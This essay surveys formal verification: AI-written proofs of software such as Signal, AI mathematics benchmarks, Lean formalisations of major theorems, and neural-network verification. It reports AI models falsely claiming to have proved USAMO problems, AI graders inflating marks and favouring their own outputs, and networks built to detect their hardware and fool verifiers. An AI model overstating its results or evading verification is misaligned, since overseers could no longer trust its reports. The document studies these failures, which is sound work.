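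EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes two kinds of proof. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, and generally show that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of its underlying ciphers. Nobody knows how to prove that those ciphers are unbreakable, so the proofs have to assume it, as they do throughout modern cryptography. The proof of protection against a future quantum computer is symbolic, meaning it assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key. It can therefore reveal flaws in how the protocol uses encryption, but not weaknesses in the encryption itself.

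As with the fuzz tests, the compiled program was a small one that calls the library, here to set up a session and exchange messages. EconoTimes notes that the proofs exclude key generation. This is a serious gap for users, because handling keys correctly doesn't help if an attacker can guess them. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* also lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, and side channels, such as the timing leak in de Moura's example, as excluded. The result is narrower than Ferreira (2026) suggested in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

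*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they covered. That could mean that the code is good or that the specification is too weak to exclude anything, so the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies of the program. EconoTimes reports that machine-checked proofs then showed that each copy violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, because a prover can fail on a correct program too. Two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a known kind, but the check does rule out a specification that any program would satisfy.

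### Why prove the compiled program

Both projects reasoned about machine code, so their proofs didn't depend on the compiler being correct. seL4's developers had reasoned about C and assumed that the compiler would translate it faithfully, but compilers sometimes don't. For example, a GCC bug that Yang and colleagues found could have made a program treat 1 as larger than 255 despite a valid proof about its C source. A proof about the compiled program would fail if the property depended on that comparison, because the proof has to follow the faulty instructions.

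A proof about the compiled program doesn't require trusting the compiler or a formal semantics of the programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that a complete model is simpler at this level. The same theory also works for programs in any language, including those written directly in machine code. If the program is statically linked, which means that the compiled file contains its own copy of every library it uses, the proof covers that supporting code too. The fuzzers that attacked lean-zip found an overflow in the Lean runtime, which no theorem covered. A memory-safety proof about the compiled program would have had to account for the addition that overflowed.

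The trusted base still includes the proof checker, the hardware, and the models of the processor and the operating system. The file on the user's computer also has to be the one the proof is about.

Leip's own project shows how specific these assumptions can get. In about six weeks, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 proved a property of a complete run of a small x86 program, from when Linux starts it to when it exits. The theorem assumes a particular processor model, no interference from outside the program, and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

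x86 is the usual instruction set for desktop computers and servers, and glibc the usual C library on Linux, which makes the work more relevant and also harder. glibc chooses its routine for comparing two pieces of text to suit the processor. The version that Leip's team had to deal with has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent in musl, a simpler library, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps when compiled for RISC-V.

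Anthropic and Theorem used musl and RISC-V but, as Leip points out, acknowledged that most people run these libraries on other processors, linked to glibc. For those people the compiler is back in the trusted base, because they have to assume that their version of the library behaves like the one in the proof. Often it will, since an overflow in the C source usually shows up whichever processor the compiler targets. The RISC-V proof is therefore good evidence about the source, but it is only evidence. The theorem itself is about the compiled RISC-V program, which hardly anyone runs.

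Some properties make sense only in machine code. A compiler can introduce a timing leak by adding a shortcut to source code that was written to take the same time for every secret key. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, work on proofs that a program has no such leak. A Hoare triple describes one run of a program, but a proof that the timing reveals nothing has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that an observer could not tell them apart. DeepMind's project excludes side channels, but proofs can cover them if someone models which instructions take longer on which data.

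### Cost and upkeep

EconoTimes reports that the Signal work took four weeks. Even if all nine people named on the paper worked on it full time, that is well under one person-year, compared with 12 for seL4's proof. The comparison is rough, because the two proofs cover different properties and the Signal work followed years of other people's work on Lean. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large drop in effort, and the old objection that proofs take too much work no longer holds for programs like these.

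Reading now makes up a larger share of the work. Reading the 26,000 trusted lines at 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the project took. Leip replies that the work on the checker and the processor model is done only once, since every later proof can reuse them, and that the statements about a particular program are much shorter than the proofs. That seems right for no-crash theorems, where a single statement served 239 harnesses. It is less true of an encryption protocol, whose security properties need their own careful definitions.

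Software also changes, and a proof about one version does not cover the next. This used to be a reason to give up on proofs of whole programs. Before Lean, de Moura created Z3, an automatic prover that helped Microsoft find thousands of defects. But according to slides from Lean, proofs of whole programs were too brittle, because a minor edit to the code could break them. An automatic prover searches for a proof, and a small change in the problem can keep it from finding one.

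Proofs about machine code are even more exposed to changes. One new line of source can move everything after it to a different address, and a new compiler version can rearrange the machine code even when nobody has edited the source. Someone then has to repair or redo the proof. AI agents did keep lean-zip's proof working through repeated rewrites, but that proof was about source code in a language designed for proofs. It is less clear how much effort agents would need to maintain 600,000 lines of proof about a compiled C program through release after release.

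The work people have to do after a change depends on the property being proved. A theorem that a program never crashes has the same statement for every version, so proving it again takes computing time but nobody needs to read anything new. If a kernel gains a feature, its specification has to describe the feature, and someone has to check the description. In either case, when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, maintainers will release the repair before the new proof is ready, and they should.

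*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives two further reasons why proofs have been rare. Old languages such as COBOL may lack a formal semantics, and people may not switch to verified code even after someone has written it. Proving theorems about existing compiled programs helps with both problems. The prover needs a model of the processor instead of COBOL, and Signal's users did not have to switch software because the theorem is about the library they already had.

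### Software that nobody has specified

The remaining obstacle is that nobody has written down what much ordinary software should do. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". The fuzz-test theorems show how far AI can get with universal properties. A rule about voters is also easy to state, although a proof would need definitions of a voter and a vote. But nobody has a formula for whether a word processor is pleasant to use or a game is fun, so the only test is to let people try them.

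In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think that as proofs get easier to produce, specifying and modelling the software becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the evidence supports them. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code project at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of Anthropic's programming kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say that it does not yet settle whether the code is correct, because the AI also produced the model and the specification.

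Even widely used software can lack a definition to check it against. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out that Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition. In practice, the language is defined by the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. A proof that CPython implements Python correctly would therefore be nearly vacuous, since any behaviour would count as correct.

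Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean and prove theorems about the copy. By November 2026 they had 613,318 lines covering 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The theorems apply to CPython only as far as the copy matches it, and the evidence for that comes from testing each function on tens of thousands of inputs. The work also produced 418 bug reports. About 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash CPython or corrupt its memory, which anyone would count as bugs. For the others, someone may have to decide whether the odd behaviour is a bug or just how Python works.

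An AI can propose the missing properties, but it cannot always tell whether they are the right ones. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read the code and documentation of more than 100 Python packages, guess what properties they should have, and test those guesses. For example, it guessed that a distribution with only positive values should never produce a negative random number, and testing this exposed a bug in NumPy, a package for numerical computing. Of 50 reports the researchers selected for review, 56% described genuine bugs. They used Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and newer models presumably guess better.

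One reasonable but wrong guess was that the function for calculating Easter in the package python-dateutil should always return a Sunday. When given certain years, it returned another day, and the agent reported a bug. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because the mode the agent had tested gives the date in the old Julian calendar, while Python calculates the day of the week from the modern one. If the agent had been writing a specification based on its guess, it could have changed a correct function to return a Sunday every time, and then proved that it did.

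## Right answers and valid proofs in AI mathematics

Mathematicians usually know what they want proved, whereas nobody had written down exactly what python-dateutil's Easter function should return. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see the difference between getting an answer right and having a reason to believe it.

### Three ways to mark a solution

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best school-age mathematicians, asks for every positive whole number k such that

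(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2, the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3. It equals 4/3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2 and 10/3 for k = 3, and it is a whole number exactly when k is even. One line of arithmetic therefore rules out every odd k. A solver who now guesses that every even k works has the right answer but has done only the easy half. The hard half is to show that even values of k work for every n.

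Most mathematics benchmarks for AI compare the final answer with a key. This is easy to do and leaves little room for dispute, but a correct guess gets full marks. The method also doesn't work when the task is to prove a stated theorem, because there is no final answer to compare.

A person or an AI model can instead read the whole solution and look for gaps. The guesser would then score badly, as long as the grader notices the missing half. But experts can take months to find a gap in a long proof.

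If the solver writes the proof in a formal language, a proof checker will reject the guess. It will also reject a good argument with one small slip, for which a human grader might take off a single point. As with programs, the checker tests the proof only against the formal statement.

### Two studies from 2025

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the six USAMO problems to 11 AI models. Some models of the time matched top human contestants in competitions that mark only a final number. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experienced human graders marked every solution out of seven, so a perfect paper would score 42. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the 11 models scored 2.0 or less. On the problem above, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. (DeepSeek's model came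 out after the contest, so it may have seen the problems in training.)

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models claimed success on all but two attempts, both by OpenAI's o3. They often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always holds. One model, QwQ, worked out that every even k satisfies the condition but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for a single boxed answer.

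Three models also marked the solutions, using a grading scheme and a correct solution. Human graders had given o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave the same solutions 19.5. Another model, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, including its own.

IneqMath, a benchmark that Sheng and colleagues presented in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), marked answers and reasoning separately. Its problems are about inequalities, but each has an answer that can be compared with a key. A simple problem of this type asks for the largest C such that a² + b² ≥ C·ab for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 suggests C = 2, which is right, but one trial doesn't show that the inequality holds for every other pair. (It does, because (a − b)² is never negative.)

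The researchers tested 29 models. One AI judge marked the final answer, and four others each checked the steps for a different common flaw. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five. Even OpenAI's o1, a leading model, got less than 10% of the problems fully right. One model's overall score was 65.5 percentage points below its score for final answers, the largest gap in the study. The judges' mistakes cannot explain a gap that wide. If each of the four step judges wrongly failed 5% of good solutions, independently of the others, about 81% of good solutions would still pass.

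The scores in both studies are long out of date. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points out of 42, enough to meet the gold-medal standard, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where human examiners mark written proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% came with some Lean code, and that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers without any. That is a small share of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but people have not yet read all of these papers closely.

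### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair the gap, working partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published the proof in 1995.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents followed a later, simplified version of Wiles's argument, so Lean did not check the 1995 paper. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem for three decades, and the formal proof probably changed few minds about whether it is true. But anyone who believes the theorem because of the 1995 proof also relies on the many published results that Wiles used, whereas the Lean proof derives everything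 from Lean's three standard axioms. Because it uses no other axioms, it can't contain the trick behind the bogus proof from Trail of Bits.

Even this theorem is easy to state wrongly. The Xena post gives a Lean version in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it unless the checker had a flaw. Anthropic avoided this kind of mistake by using a tool to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts check.

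Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, but his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to repeat the check. He would not comment on the result until he had seen the code compile, which it did on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

A group is a set of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube onto itself, in which combining any two gives another in the set and each can be undone by one in the set. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups places each one in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles, and hardly anyone could check all of it.

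Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed AI agents to write a Lean version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) reports that the project found counterexamples to an assertion used in the theorem's 1986 proof. Axiom proved the theorem another way.

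This check therefore added much more to human review than the check of Fermat's Last Theorem did. The flaw had been in print for forty years, in a proof that other mathematicians relied on. The theorem was true even though the proof was flawed, which is a milder version of what IneqMath found in AI models.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the Xena post, it depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. At 100 lines an hour, reading them would take about a week and a half of full-time work. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

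This makes sense for some mistakes, though it sounds circular. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described a different group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would reject every attempt to prove it. A definition that was too broad would not make the proof fail in this way. If the definition of one family accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, but vacuous.

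### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Human experts had studied the proofs of those two theorems for decades. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new AI-written proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method does fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

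Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

2^(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c, the exponent is smaller than cn once n is large enough. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The fraction in this bound also shrinks to zero, so it still refutes the hypothesis.

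In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm that achieves OpenAI's bound tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No test could have shown the speedup, because on any input that fits in a computer the algorithm would run no faster than trying every setting.

Lean also checks a new result much sooner than human reviewers do. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to examine its proof, and a month later they had not published a verdict. Human reviewers can also miss errors for a long time. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), László Babai's celebrated algorithm for comparing networks had been public for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it.

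Novaknown's headline is misleading, because Lean checked Anthropic's proof. Other copies of the AI compared the Lean version with the printed paper. Anthropic kept the file containing the formal statement short so that people could read it, but wrote in the paper that "no person is known to have checked it". Totó Busnello, a volunteer, has since read Anthropic's and OpenAI's formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound.

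Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers count them on a model of an ordinary computer. Complexity theorists routinely move between such models without comment, but Lean requires a proof. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out the gap on the day of the announcement and eleven days later reported machine-checked proofs covering it, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose.

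Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) shows how much work such steps can take. Fortnow considers a short, well-known proof about randomised algorithms that at one point needs n^k · 2^(−n) to be less than 1. This fails for some short inputs (for k = 2 and n = 3 the value is 9/8), so those inputs need a separate argument in Lean. The proof also relies on a computer being able to evaluate a certain simple formula quickly, which Fortnow had thought too obvious to mention but found very complicated to formalise.

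Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs for people to read, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's.

### Proving the wrong statement

Some of the Lean code in OpenAI's October release doesn't state the result announced in its paper. The Xena post counts about 38 such cases among 290 theorems with Lean code. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked the whole conjecture, but someone who saw the paper listed with Lean code could easily assume it had.

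In November 2025, an AI system proved a misstated problem, although the problem's Lean translation was apparently faithful. The mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, on problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. The problem had been open for about thirty years. Aristotle found a proof within hours and wrote it in Lean.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. In the version Aristotle worked on, the sums may include the zeroth power of each number, which is 1, so the available terms are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By an old result called Brown's criterion, the terms of such a list can be added to make every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by more than 1. This list meets both conditions,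 as do the others that the problem allows. In the harder version, the sums may use only higher powers, so the list no longer starts with 1 and the criterion doesn't apply.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, wrote in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had asked both an easier and a harder version of the problem, and that the proof appears to have no bearing on the harder one, which comes from the original paper. He thought Erdős might have miswritten the easier version in two later collections, but called this pure speculation.

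Alexeev said he believed the formal statement was faithful to the problem on the website, and Bloom agreed that the proof was correct. But the website stated an easier version of the problem. Lean's Comparator would not have caught this, because anyone who wrote its file of intended statements from that page would have copied the easier version.

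## Whether a trained AI model can itself be proved correct

Lean checked the proofs that Aristotle and other AI systems wrote, but nothing in those proofs concerns how the systems themselves will behave. When people talk about proving AI correct, they may mean any of three claims:

1. A program that an AI wrote meets its specification.
2. The software that runs an AI model works correctly.
3. The model itself behaves as it should.

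The fuzz tests and the AI-written proofs about Signal dealt with ordinary programs, and the software that runs a model is also an ordinary program. It reads the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and uses them in many multiplications and additions. Someone could prove that this software never crashes and always does the arithmetic correctly, but the model could still answer every question wrongly because its weights were faulty.

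A proof about the model's behaviour has to start from its weights. A trained network is a mathematical function, like the absolute value, so people can prove theorems about it. But someone who proves a division program correct knows what each line is for and uses that to find the loop invariant. Nobody chose a network's weights one by one, and in a large model nobody knows what most of them do. Researchers have therefore concentrated on simple properties that a tool can check by calculation.

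### Pictures close to a given picture

The property they have studied most comes from a well-known weakness of neural networks. A change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice can make a network give it a different label. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define what it means for a network not to have this weakness. Their networks give every possible label a score and choose the label with the highest. Suppose a network gives the picture x₀ the label t. It is locally robust at x₀, within a distance ε, if

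for every picture x whose pixel values are all within ε of those in x₀, t scores higher on x than any other label does.

This specification is precise because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. A network that labels a cat "dog" is still locally robust at that picture if it gives every nearby picture the same label, and a network that labels everything "dog" is locally robust everywhere. A proof of local robustness is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the labels are right, usually accuracy on a test set.

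### Bounding the output of a small network

A tool cannot try every nearby picture, but it can calculate how far the output could move. Take a network with two inputs and one output:

f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 1

Here ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose a positive output means "dog", and someone wants to prove that the label stays the same when each input varies by up to 0.1.

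Then x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1. So 2x₁ − x₂ is between 1.7 and 2.3, and x₁ + x₂ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is therefore between 1.7 − 1.2 + 1 = 1.5 and 2.3 − 0.8 + 1 = 2.5. These limits are called interval bounds. A few lines of arithmetic have proved that the output is positive for infinitely many inputs.

If each input can now vary by up to 0.5, the first term is between 0.5 and 3.5 and the second is between 0 and 2, so the lower bound is 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5. The proof fails, even though the output is never below 0.5. The calculation combined the smallest first term, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the largest second term, which needs x₁ = 1.5, and no input has both values. The bound is correct but too loose to complete the proof, so the tool has to return "unknown".

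One remedy is to split the range of x₁ into four equal parts and bound each separately. The lower bounds are then 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which proves the property. But the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and splitting each one's range into four would give 4^3,072 cases.

Another remedy is to track how the terms depend on the inputs. Neither term can be negative here, so f simplifies to x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, and its minimum is exactly 0.5. In a larger network, some terms may be positive for some inputs and negative for others, so a tool has to enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose. The best tools combine these linear bounds with carefully chosen splits. Jia and Rinard distinguish complete verifiers, which either prove a property or find a counterexample, from incomplete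 ones, which may do neither, though even a complete verifier can run out of time.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so AI is speeding up this kind of proof as well.

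The smallest network had about 100 weights and the largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, had 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties, but some of them allowed only one pixel to change, which makes them much easier to prove than properties that let every pixel change.

One set of 45 smaller networks advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 weights, and the specifications cover what the advice is, not just whether it changes. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some properties took days. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

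Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition included two that classify small pictures. They had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, compared with billions or more in language models, and were right about 60% of the time. α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 123 of the 200 pictures, even though no pixel value could change by more than 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark excluded most pictures with known counterexamples, so false proofs would rarely have been caught there, and ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results elsewhere.

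Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier trained this way that labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that changes of up to 2/255 would not alter it. When the developers aimed for robustness to changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

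Each of those proofs covers only images close to one test picture, and a new photograph will almost certainly not be close enough to any test picture to be covered. Running the verifier on the new photograph will show only whether small changes to it can change its label. The 66.0% counts proofs, but it is still a statistic about a test set.

The competition's main benchmark for language shows how much harder it is to define "nearby" for text. In one part, a network of about 4,000 weights decides whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. A separate model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Each box in the benchmark is the smallest that contains the numbers for a set of paraphrases of one sentence, and the network must give every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not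 correspond to any sentence, since it can be any point in the box. Even when the network passes, the proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers or paraphrases that fall outside the box.

### Proofs that rounding can break

The interval calculation above used exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot hold that many digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The order of a network's additions depends on the chip and the software library, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

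Jia and Rinard used these small differences to find counterexamples to "verified" robustness. They dimmed a picture until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, barely reported that the network was robust around it. They then found the permitted nearby picture that came closest to changing the label, and made random changes of less than a millionth to it until the network gave a different label when actually run. They did a separate search for each of five ways of running the same type of network on ordinary processors and graphics chips, because each had its own rounding errors.

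*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test pictures, within the distance certified as safe, so the problem is not limited to the specially dimmed pictures, which might never come up in practice.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and designed networks to make verifiers give wrong results. Their networks detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions. A network could in principle compute the sum above, which gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another, and use the result to switch between two behaviours. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They distinguish a proof about exact arithmetic from a proof about what the deployed network computes, and argue that the second takes much more computation. Part of the difficulty is that the order of additions can vary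 even between runs on the same machine, as *TAO* (2025) also describes.

Rounding does not invalidate a proof with a wide margin. When the inputs of the small network vary by 0.1, its output stays above 1.5, and rounding changes that by less than a millionth. Rounding is more likely to invalidate a proof when the margin is narrow, when errors build up over millions of operations, or when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. Jia and Rinard think adjusting a verifier's settings cannot solve the problem and verifiers have to account for rounding in their calculations.

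The competition has had to deal with rounding too. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed version of one software package. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts are now repeatable but still depend on that package.

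Most of these verdicts are also not machine-checked proofs. When a tool reports that a property holds, users have to trust the whole tool, not just a small kernel. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The winner received one penalty, while NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received 94. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check.

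### Truthful answers and harmless ones

Faster tools would not be enough to prove that a chatbot tells the truth, because nobody has an accepted specification of that. One might try

for every question, the model's answer is true.

To use this specification in a proof, someone would have to define truth for every sentence the model could produce. A database of facts would cover only the facts in it. The specification is also too weak, since a model that always replied "Some questions are hard" would satisfy it. Requiring a complete and correct answer would rule that model out, but would need an answer key for every possible question.

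Harm is no easier to define, because it depends on what people do with an answer. A list of the doses at which common medicines become dangerous could help a nurse or a poisoner. The text is the same in both cases, so no property of the text alone can distinguish the harmful use from the harmless one.

Developers could instead train a second model to recognise harmful text, and specify that the chatbot never shows users anything the second model flags. They could make this true by adding a filter that blocks all flagged answers. The proof would then be easy, but it would be about the filter and would hold for any chatbot. Developers would still have to test how often the second model misses harmful text.

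Some properties of a language model, such as never revealing a particular password, are easy to specify but hard to prove for every prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten pieces. A verifier that can only submit prompts and read the answers may have to try them all, but one that uses the model's weights can do better, for example with interval bounds that cover infinitely many inputs at once. The paper argues that this requires a compact description of the set of prompts, such as a pattern that they all match.

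### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to prove claims about an AI system's effects, not just its outputs. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

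One of the competition's benchmarks applies this idea on a small scale. A small neural network steers a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, and the specification is that the drone settles at its target. A tool proves this by using a second function, V, which measures how far the drone is from settling, and showing that V falls at every step. (Turing and Floyd proved in much the same way that programs finish.) The two best tools resolved all 80 tasks, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The world model here is another small network, trained to imitate the equations of the drone's motion. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only if the world model is accurate and leaves out nothing important, such as wind.

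The best-known criticisms concern the world model and the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by Nora Ammann, names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson focuses on one of the proposal's examples, a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proven limit on the risk of harm. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a whole body would also require data about that body, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal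 Verification is Overrated*, saying the proposal asks for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could specify misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. He points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a proof is about the model answering them.

Dickson says the proposal's supporters mostly expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a research programme based on the proposal, replied that this was unfair because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This reply addresses the charge of promising certainty, but Dickson's main objection remains, because a proven limit of one in a million on the probability of harm is no more reliable than the world model used to calculate it.

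A stronger reply is that the world model can leave out detail as long as it errs on the side of caution. The DNA machine, for example, could treat every sequence as dangerous unless it appeared on a list of harmless ones, so nobody would need to simulate a body. But a model can be so cautious that it rules out almost everything useful, just as the interval bound of −0.5 was correct but proved nothing. One commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it, and nobody seems to have a good answer.

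Another commenter under the same reply called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both cautious and informative. The commenter added that if a system's safety were guaranteed, monitoring it for anomalies while it runs would be pointless. This second point is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show when the world no longer matches the model.

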